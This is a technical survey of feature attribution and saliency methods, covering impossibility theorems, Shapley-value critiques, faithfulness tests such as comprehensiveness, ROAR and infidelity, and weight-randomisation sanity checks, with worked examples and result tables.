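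Someone wants to know how the output changes as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. They have two possible behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them using only the attribution at x. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Feature j is continuous, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range being asked about.
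- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

Let p₀ be the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and p₁ the lowest over all models with the second. Then, for every way of turning scores into verdicts,

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

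A coin toss that ignores the model already reaches 1.

Two loan models that use only income show why. The applicant's income is 2, in some unit, and the baseline is 0. Model A computes x/2. Model B computes x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's income, so every complete method gives income a score of 1. But a small rise in the applicant's income increases model A's output and lowers model B's. We can construct such examples for any score and any local behaviour, because we can adjust the model outside the local region to produce the required total.

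This result covers the worst case, and trained networks might rarely look like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers tested single pixels and estimated SHAP by hiding blocks of pixels.

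The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores of attribution methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Later summaries have overstated it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Under the theorem, the scores still divide the difference between this output and the baseline's, as they are defined to do. The theorem also does not cover a class of models known to be simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a compatible conclusion, that a local explanation of a complex model carries information about it only if we may also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation holds nearby.

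Questions about nearby inputs have a direct answer, which is to run the model on them. If the change is small enough, the gradient will do, but how small depends on the model. For a larger range, suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. To find out whether it changes by at least ε as the feature moves over a range of length δ, the analyst tries n random values in that range and looks for a changed output. This never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a real change as

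1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five queries find the change 92% of the time. A change at the very edge of the range is harder to hit, so it takes about twice as many. The number of queries grows exponentially when several features may have to change together, and ten pixels of a watermark would take an estimated total of roughly 20,000. The analyst also has to know L, which is rarely obvious for a neural network. Still, painting over the hospital's mark and rerunning the scan classifier is a query of this kind, and a single run shows whether that change matters.

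### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object even to exactly calculated Shapley scores. They judge a feature by whether it helps to guarantee the prediction. They look for sets of features that, when fixed at their current values, keep the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A set counts only if dropping any feature from it would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

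One of their examples can be pictured as an alarm with three sensors, x1 to x3, and a power switch, x4. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly two sensors are triggered. When the power is on and all three sensors are triggered, the alarm is silent. Fixing the three sensors in that state guarantees silence, with or without power. Every set of inputs that guarantees silence must include all three sensors, so the power switch is irrelevant. Turning the power off would leave the alarm silent, whereas resetting any one sensor would set it off.

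The Shapley values, with absent features equally likely to be on or off, are −0.12 for each sensor and 0.17 for the power switch, so the irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Turning the power on raises the probability of an alarm by 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 0 when none, one, two and all three of the sensors, respectively, are known to be triggered, and the average of these increases is 0.17. The power switch gets a positive score because it matters to someone who doesn't know the state of every sensor, even though it doesn't matter in the state that the score is supposed to explain.

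The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2023, but anyone can check this example by hand. The example does not show how often such cases occur. The earlier *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raised the question of whether Boolean functions with such misleading scores exist, and Huang and Marques-Silva prove that they do for any number of features from four up. For five features, their lower bound guarantees only 15 functions, out of about 4.3 billion, in which an irrelevant feature scores above a relevant one. They call the bound loose, and the true number may be far higher, but the proof cannot show that trained models often behave this way.

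*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), the main reply to the critics, is by the critics themselves. It argues that the fault lies solely in the value function, not in Shapley's formula. The usual function averages the model's output over the absent features. An alternative sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. For the silent alarm, v(S) is then 1 only when S contains all three sensors, so the Shapley values become one third for each sensor and zero for the power switch. Changing only the baseline is not enough, because setting every absent feature to "off" still gives the power switch a score of 0.25 and each sensor −0.08.

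*The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that value functions of the new kind remove all the known problems. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) turns the goal into an explicit requirement that a feature score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. This requirement is right for someone who wants to know what guarantees a prediction, but poor for dividing a house price among features, because almost every feature helps determine the exact price and the reader wants to know how large each effect is.

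### What theory excludes and what it leaves to testing

Theory can exclude a metric only after someone has stated precisely what the scores are for. Haufe and colleagues call for such formal statements in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). The purpose also determines how much each kind of error matters. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of changes for a loan applicant to make should contain no false positives, because the applicant will act on it, while a scientist looking for protein interactions may accept some false positives to avoid missing a real interaction.

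The purpose of an explanation rules out some metrics. If the scores must add up to the change in output, the gradient, occlusion and LIME are unsuitable. If unused features must score zero, Shapley values with conditional removal are unsuitable. For a flexible model, neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients can establish whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. If the reader needs to know which features guarantee the prediction, Shapley values based on average outputs can rank the wrong feature first.

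No metric can meet certain combinations of requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If that holds, a team with strongly correlated features has to decide which of the three to give up before it compares metrics.

The remaining metrics still need testing on the actual model. An axiom applies to the exact formula, so it can't show whether the software drew enough samples to estimate a Shapley value. Theory also can't determine how wide SmoothGrad's noise should be, or how well a linear approximation fits a particular network over the range that matters. A faithfulness test can measure that fit, provided it changes the inputs in the way the question describes. In the life-expectancy experiment, using random noise instead of zeros changed which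 methods performed best.

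## Measuring how well scores match the model's behaviour

An importance metric can meet several axioms and still be useless. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a method that assigns every pixel the same score. Its scores can add up to the model's output, and they are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, but they don't separate the pixels that matter from the ones that don't. Testing whether scores make that distinction correctly requires changing the input and seeing how the model responds. Most faithfulness tests either remove the highest-ranked features, or alter the input at random and compare the change in output with the change the scores predict.

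### Six tests

Let R be the set of features that an explanation names as important, usually the k features with the highest scores. Two of the most common tests are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

An importance metric does well if its comprehensiveness is high, because removing the important features should weaken the prediction, and its sufficiency is low, because those features should support the prediction on their own.

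*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) built both tests into a benchmark of seven text datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The benchmark scores an explanation's plausibility by its overlap with those passages and its faithfulness by the two tests, where f is the probability of the predicted class. For an attribution, it averages each test's scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question and offer the tests as a starting point.

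A deletion curve records the output as a program removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the curve should be small. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so its area should be large. AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is a version of the deletion test that averages the falls over the first L steps:

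AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top k)], for k from 0 to L

These tests use only the order of the scores. The last two also use their sizes. Faithfulness correlation takes many sets S of n features and compares the fall in output with the sum of their scores:

faithfulness correlation = corr(f(x) − f(x without S), Σ aᵢ for i in S)

Infidelity subtracts a change I from the input, uses the scores to predict the effect, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

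infidelity = mean of (Σ aᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

An attribution with every score doubled has the same correlation as before, but its infidelity changes.

### The tests on a model with three features

For the model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, occlusion gives attributions of (3, 4, 4) and the Shapley value gives (3, 2, 2).

Suppose we take only the top-scoring feature from each explanation. This is x1 for the Shapley value and x2 for occlusion, where x2 ties with x3. Comprehensiveness is 3 for x1 and 4 for x2, the same as their occlusion scores. If we keep only x1, the program's output is 3 and sufficiency is 4. If we keep only x2, the output is 0 and sufficiency is 7. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, so x2 does better on comprehensiveness and x1 does better on sufficiency.

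Both results reverse when each explanation includes two features. Occlusion selects x2 and x3, while the Shapley value selects x1 and either x2 or x3. The table shows the result of every test.

| Test | Better if | (3, 4, 4) | (3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one feature named | Higher | **4** | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness, two features named | Higher | 4 | **7** |
| Sufficiency, one feature named | Lower | 7 | **4** |
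| Sufficiency, two features named | Lower | **3** | 4 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 3.17 | **2.5** |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 2.5 | **3.17** |
| Faithfulness correlation, sets of one | Higher | **1** | −1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, sets of two | Higher | −1 | **1** |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Lower | **0** | 2.67 |
| Infidelity, removing all three together | Lower | 16 | **0** |
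| Infidelity, adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 | Lower | **0.03** | 0.35 |

For the deletion curve, occlusion's order gives outputs of 7, 3, 3 and 0, and the Shapley order gives 7, 4, 0 and 0. Occlusion lowers the output more in the first step, but its second step removes x3, which has no effect once x2 is gone. If the curve stopped after one step, occlusion would score better.

The correlations change from perfectly positive to perfectly negative because of the joint term. Occlusion's scores match the fall from removing any single feature, but adding the scores for x2 and x3 counts the joint term twice. The scores therefore predict the largest fall for removing this pair, which actually causes the smallest.

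Infidelity averaged over all seven possible removals is 4.57 for occlusion and 2.29 for the Shapley value. The scores with the lowest possible infidelity, 1.43, are (3.5, 2.5, 2.5), and none of the five importance metrics from the start of the report produces them.

Other examples also have a joint term. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four on/off features, whose output never falls when a feature is switched on, and compares three attributions for it. The first attribution scored best on infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second on sufficiency (13, against 19 and 14), and the third on comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15).

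### What each test takes the scores to mean

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form and showed that each rewritten test ranks explanations in the same order as the original. The six tests above can be written in this form as follows.

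| Test | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | x without the named features | Output falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features | Output stays high | One comparison |
| AOPC | x without the top k, for several k | Output falls | Average |
| Insertion | Baseline plus the top k, for several k | Output is high | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x without random sets of n features | The fall is larger where the scores sum to more | Correlation |
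| Infidelity | x after random changes | The change equals the predicted one | Average squared error |

Tests can score the same explanation differently depending on whether they count the direction of the change in output. PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and unimportant features) measure the absolute change, whereas comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls. Suppose a review contains one damning sentence but the model still rates it positive. Removing the sentence raises the positive score, so naming it as important raises an explanation's PGI score but lowers its comprehensiveness score.

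Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why two tests disagree. The tests might rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, fill in the same general idea differently, or measure the same quantity imperfectly. Better measurement, such as using more samples, would reduce disagreement of the third kind. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most differences between tests are of the second kind, where the tests share a general idea but fill it in differently.

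One of their arguments is that all eight tests share a standard, since each uses the model's outputs on altered inputs to judge an explanation. This is weak support, because their framework allows only tests of that kind. Their better argument is that a list of important features has no definite meaning until someone interprets it. Naming x2 could mean that the prediction depends on x2, which is true of the example model, or that x2 is enough to support the prediction, which is false. A test's designer has to choose one reading before the test can check anything.

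If they are right, a majority vote among tests makes little sense. The Shapley value scores best in six rows of the table above and occlusion in five, but adding another row would be enough to change that. The choice of test has to depend on how people will use the explanation, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. A doctor who takes a highlighted region to mean "without this, the model would not have reported a lesion" needs comprehensiveness. A reader who checks only the highlighted sentences of a long document needs sufficiency, because those sentences alone have to support the answer. Someone who will treat the scores as amounts needs infidelity, computed over the changes they care about.

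Researchers often use good test results to support a broader claim. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) introduces an importance metric that generates 50 altered copies of an input that change the model's decision and 50 that don't. It scores each feature by how little its values overlap between the two groups. On two medical datasets, Conti, Parafita and Brando report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than existing metrics and conclude that their explanations are more faithful. These two tests can support the claim that CID picks features the model depends on, but they can't show that a score of 0.8 means twice as much as a score of 0.4, because neither test uses the sizes of the scores.

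### How much tests disagree on trained models

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners and different questionnaires give consistent results. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the importance metrics. Krippendorff's α measures the consistency of those rankings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

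An α of 1 means the faithfulness test ranks the metrics in the same order on every image, and an α of 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The study also checked whether different tests agree about the same metric's attributions.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, which it did with 86% accuracy. They then applied AOPC and a single-pixel version of faithfulness correlation to four importance metrics and to an edge detector, which ignores the network. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the dataset's average or a random colour, and this choice significantly affected the results. The two tests had high variance, could be unreliable for individual images, and did not measure the same underlying quantity. The researchers conclude that rankings of importance metrics based on such tests can be untrustworthy.

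*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts the same requirement, that a test used to choose a metric should ideally rank the candidates in the same order on every image. This may be too strict, because one importance metric could be better on pictures with a single object and another on crowded scenes, in which case a perfect test would change its ranking. Inconsistent rankings are also a bigger problem for a doctor deciding whether to trust the explanation of one scan than for a team choosing one metric for thousands of images, since an average over many images can be stable when the individual results are not.

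*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found the same kind of conflict on classifiers for tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found it in written explanations, after applying two faithfulness tests to four language models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations on average, with a range of 36% to 54% across models. If each result were a coin toss, they would differ 50% of the time. In 104 of an average of 150 disagreements per model, the first test passed an explanation that the second failed, so the second test may simply be stricter.

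### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, many of which are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the scan classifier gives a lesion a probability of 0.9, and covering the ten squares that an importance metric ranks highest with grey lowers it to 0.3, for a comprehensiveness of 0.6. If covering ten random squares lowers the probability to 0.5, grey patches alone may account for 0.4 of that fall. Comparing the metric with random squares corrects for the average damage, but not for any extra damage caused by where the metric puts its patches, for example if one large grey block disrupts the network more than ten scattered squares.

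**Retraining.** Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a constant.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
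4. Measure how far its accuracy falls below the original network's.

The retrained network is used to blank pixels, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. On ImageNet, a network retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy no more than random removal did. Only some metrics that combine many noisy gradients, by squaring them or taking their variance, did better than random removal.

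ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the original, though, so it has the same weakness as LOCO. If two features are exact copies and the original model uses only one, removing either and retraining leaves accuracy unchanged. A correct attribution then gets the same result as one that assigns the importance to the unused copy.

Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments for two other reasons. It scores an importance metric over a whole dataset, so it can't assess a single attribution, and it takes a lot of computing because a model must be retrained for each metric at each fraction of pixels removed.

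**Training with removal.** *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) changes the original model's training instead. The model is trained on texts with words missing, so the texts used in the test resemble its training data. This avoids ROAR's main weakness, because the tested model is also the one in use. However, a team has to plan for the test before training, so the method can't be used on a model that someone else built.

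The same paper compares importance metrics with a program that searches directly for the set of words that gives the best test result. On six text datasets, the search beat the next best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. The search should do well on the test score because it optimises that score, so these margins are weak evidence that its explanations are better for any other purpose.

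*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which keeps the original model and improves the replacements for missing pixels. It fills in each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

Retraining has a further flaw, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If an importance metric selects exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a hole shaped like a 7, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the digit from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the metric gets a bad score even though it found the right pixels. ROAD makes the shape harder to see by filling the hole from its surroundings. It also needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. The filling depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values,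 so ROAD does not carry over to words or table columns.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 ways of filling in removed features, from an average colour to pictures generated by a diffusion model, and found that different fillings led to contradictory rankings of the importance metrics. They got consistent rankings by running the deletion test twice, once removing the most important features first and once the least important first, and taking the difference between the areas under the two curves. Strange inputs distort both curves, so much of the distortion cancels. On the three-feature model, this difference is 0.67 for the Shapley value and −0.67 for occlusion. Consistency across fillings is an advantage, but the deletion test still gives better scores to attributions that define importance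 the way the test does.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes removing part of the information about each word instead of removing or keeping the whole word. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The paper's version of comprehensiveness sets each number to zero with a probability equal to the word's importance score, so a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For sufficiency, the score is the probability of keeping each number. This approach needs no cut-off between important and unimportant words, and two attributions with the same top words can get different results if their scores differ.

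The old and new tests were compared by counting how often each one ranked a real attribution above random scores for the same text. The comparison covered four text tasks and five importance metrics.

| Test | Ordinary removal | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39% | 53% |
| Sufficiency | 35% | 46% |

Partial removal does better in both rows, but picking at random would select the real attribution half the time. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and both tests treat any removal that raises the model's score as having no effect. Even so, a test that ranks real scores above random ones in 53% of cases is a poor basis for judging a single explanation. Judging the tests by these figures also assumes that real attributions are usually more faithful than random scores, which is likely but is what a faithfulness test is supposed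 to establish.

Changing the test also changed the ranking of the metrics. DeepLIFT beat random scores in 37% of cases under ordinary comprehensiveness, the second-lowest rate of the five metrics, and in 56% under partial removal, the highest. Results under partial removal depend on the scale of the scores. If an attribution gave every word a score of 1, the test would delete the whole text and the attribution would look highly comprehensive, so the comparison is fair only if all the scores are on a common scale.

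**Fine-tuning a copy.** *F-Fidelity* (2025) trains a copy of the model a little further on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because the missing parts don't depend on any explanation, their shape can't reveal the correct answer as it can under ROAR, and the same copy can be used to test every importance metric. The test then removes only a random portion of the features that the explanation names, so that no input loses more than the copy was trained on.

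*F-Fidelity* checked its test by deliberately damaging good explanations to different degrees. The test ranked them from least to most damaged more accurately than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. The objection to ROAR still applies in a milder form, since further training could change which features the copy of the model uses. A team can check for this by comparing the copy's predictions with the original's on intact inputs, although two models can make the same predictions using different features.

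### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Another approach tests explanations without removing features. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reason in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's output from the explanation alone.

They apply this to four methods for tabular data. SHAP and LIME produce attributions, while the other two produce a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when the feature is set to each value in turn and the other features keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in prediction over narrow ranges of the feature, which avoids most unrealistic combinations of feature values.

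To turn attributions into curves, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training cases by the value of a feature, divide them into 20 groups and average the feature's scores within each group. They then add up the curves cⱼ to predict the output for a new case:

g(x) = c₀ + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

Only the constant c₀, which sets the average level, is adjusted. The test result is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that g reproduces on cases the explanation has not used. R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

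For the model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3, suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. Adding up the partial dependence curves gives 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 1. This sum differs from the model's output by exactly 1 at every input, so R² is 1 − 1/5.25, or 0.81. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other sum of single-feature curves can do better when the features are independent. The remaining 19% of the variance comes from the interaction between x2 and x3, which such curves cannot express. A low R² can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the model relies on interactions.

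Some ways of rebuilding the predictions would be useless as a test of the scores. For example, one could estimate a new case's output by adding up the SHAP scores of each nearby training case and averaging the totals. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so this amounts to averaging the model's predictions for the neighbours, and invented scores with the same totals would work just as well.

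**Checking the test itself.** Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations in known ways and checked whether the intact version scored higher than the damaged one. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve's values so that the effects had the right sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. They compared their own test with five existing ones:

| Test | Intact version preferred to noisy ones | Intact version preferred to shuffled one |
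|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94–99% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding predictions | 93–98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 76–96% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36–37% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 33–34% | 28.3% |

Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features. They usually gave the damaged explanation the better result, because noise tends to inflate a few scores. Subhash and colleagues treat compactness and faithfulness as separate properties, and these results are a good reason to keep them separate in any comparison.

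Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a test that rates the shuffled version as better, as infidelity did, is not measuring faithfulness. Their settings may partly explain infidelity's result. They computed it with small random changes to the input, for which the ideal scores are close to the model's slopes, but they tested contribution scores. Shanklin and colleagues' account implies that this version of infidelity tests those scores for a property they aren't meant to have.

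When ranking the four methods on a given model, their own test agreed moderately with two of the others, with average rank correlations of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. They do not claim it is better than faithfulness correlation, since the difference between the two in the table could easily be due to chance.

The main experiment used 13 real datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random training/test splits of each dataset. The first column of results adds up the curves as they are, while the second adds them up after a regression has rescaled each one.

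| Source of the curves | R², curves as they are | R², curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| The model's own predictions, averaged by feature value | – | 0.781 |

SHAP came first and LIME last, and both gaps were too large to put down to chance across the 13 datasets. PDP and ALE were too close to rank. Rescaling shrinks SHAP's lead over LIME from 0.258 to 0.061, so most of LIME's deficit comes from scores that are too small. LIME penalises large coefficients, which shrinks its scores. For someone who uses LIME only to rank features, the deficit would be smaller than the first column suggests.

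The last row is a control that uses no explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer grouped the cases by feature value, averaged the model's predictions in each group, and rescaled the resulting curves. They say this control did worse than every explanation method, but they compared it directly only with SHAP, ALE and PDP. LIME's rescaled result of 0.762 is below the control's 0.781, so on these datasets averaging the models' predictions reproduced the models slightly better than LIME did.

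SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On five simulated datasets with independent features, it scored 0.005 below PDP, as the proof implies. Selbæk and Hammer attribute SHAP's lead on real data entirely to dependence between features. This fits their theory, but the real datasets differ from the simulated ones in other ways, including the strength and form of their interactions. They also simulated datasets with correlated features, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but they don't report the difference between SHAP and PDP on them. They dropped one real dataset because PDP failed so badly on one model there that it dominated the averages.

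The test's design may also favour SHAP, because the test adds up scores and SHAP scores add up to the model's output by definition. For SHAP, only the averaging into curves loses information. That advantage is fair if readers will add up the scores themselves, so a developer who wants an overall picture of how a tabular model responds to each feature has some reason to prefer SHAP to LIME. The ranking matters less to a loan applicant, because averaging over thousands of cases can hide a bad explanation of a single case.

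## Testing scores on models whose answer is known

The faithfulness tests in the previous section evaluate an attribution without a correct one to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up tests where they know part of the answer in advance. They can replace a model's weights with random numbers, which should change its explanations. They can generate data for which they can calculate every feature's importance. Or they can plant a feature in the training data that the model has to use, and check whether an importance metric detects it.

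### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for saliency maps, which are attributions for images drawn as pictures. The first randomises the network's weights:

1. Draw the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Work down through the layers in the same way until nothing the network learned remains.
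4. Compare each new map with the original.

If the map hardly changes, it didn't depend on what the network had learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels among the training images and train a new network on the shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

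Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Both behaved like metric B in the chest-scan example, which highlighted lesions regardless of how the model used them.

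For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the map after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores reflected the resemblance to the original map. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

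Simple arithmetic can produce this split. A black pixel has the value zero, so gradient × input gives it a score of zero whatever the gradient is. Suppose 20% of an image's pixels are not black, and two networks have unrelated gradients that are positive as often as negative. The rank correlation between their maps is then about 0 for signed scores but about 0.98 for absolute ones, because both maps come from the same image and have zeros at the same pixels.

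### Why a random network can draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. They attribute the resemblance to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

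Suppose a network applies the random filter (1, −3, 1) along a row of pixels. Each unit adds the brightness of its pixel's two neighbours, subtracts three times the pixel's own brightness, and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum over all units. Where the brightness is uniformly 1 or uniformly 4, the filter gives −1 or −4, so the units output zero. Where the brightness jumps from 1 to 4, one unit outputs 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. The gradient of the network's output is therefore 1, −3 and 1 for the three pixels around the jump and zero everywhere else, so it traces the edge even though the filter was never trained.

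### Objections to the randomisation tests

On a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case two faithful maps would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task therefore confounds the test, because it determines both the images and what a trained model learns. They propose measuring the effect of training on the map for image x across several tasks t:

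effect = Σ [map(x, model trained on t) − map(x, random model)] · Pr(t | x)

This is the original test when the sum includes only the usual task. The new version adds tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first type of object. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, whereas they highlighted both photographs for a random network.

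This refutes the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But the evidence is example pictures judged by eye, and the original result still holds for ordinary photographs. A bird's outline in a Guided Backpropagation map doesn't show that the network has learned anything about birds.

A metric can also do well on the test for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common way to compare two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

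(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. If an importance metric returned random noise, the covariance would be about zero and the index would be close to its minimum, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success may come from this.

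Randomising from the top also preserves some of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake behind a fish, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group matches it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely change the output.

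Binder and colleagues were trying to explain why two kinds of test disagreed. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, did badly in randomisation tests. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell, both methods did better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This result calls for some caution, because several of the researchers had helped to introduce LRP and because such removal tests can also be unreliable. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels reduced a VGG-16 network's performance faster than masking the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. The arguments about noise and surviving signals, however, don't depend on the removal test.

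Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend randomising the model only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the metrics that pass.

### Repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the weight test with two new versions. One reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before the comparison, and randomises the layers from the bottom up so that fewer learned signals survive. Gradient-based metrics did worse in this version, as expected from the argument about noise. However, the largest gap between metrics shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains at most a small part of the differences.

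The other version doesn't compare maps with each other. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after every weight has become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

None of the ten importance metrics did best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Even when all the network's weights were random, no metric produced maps as disordered as random scores. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the metrics underperform.

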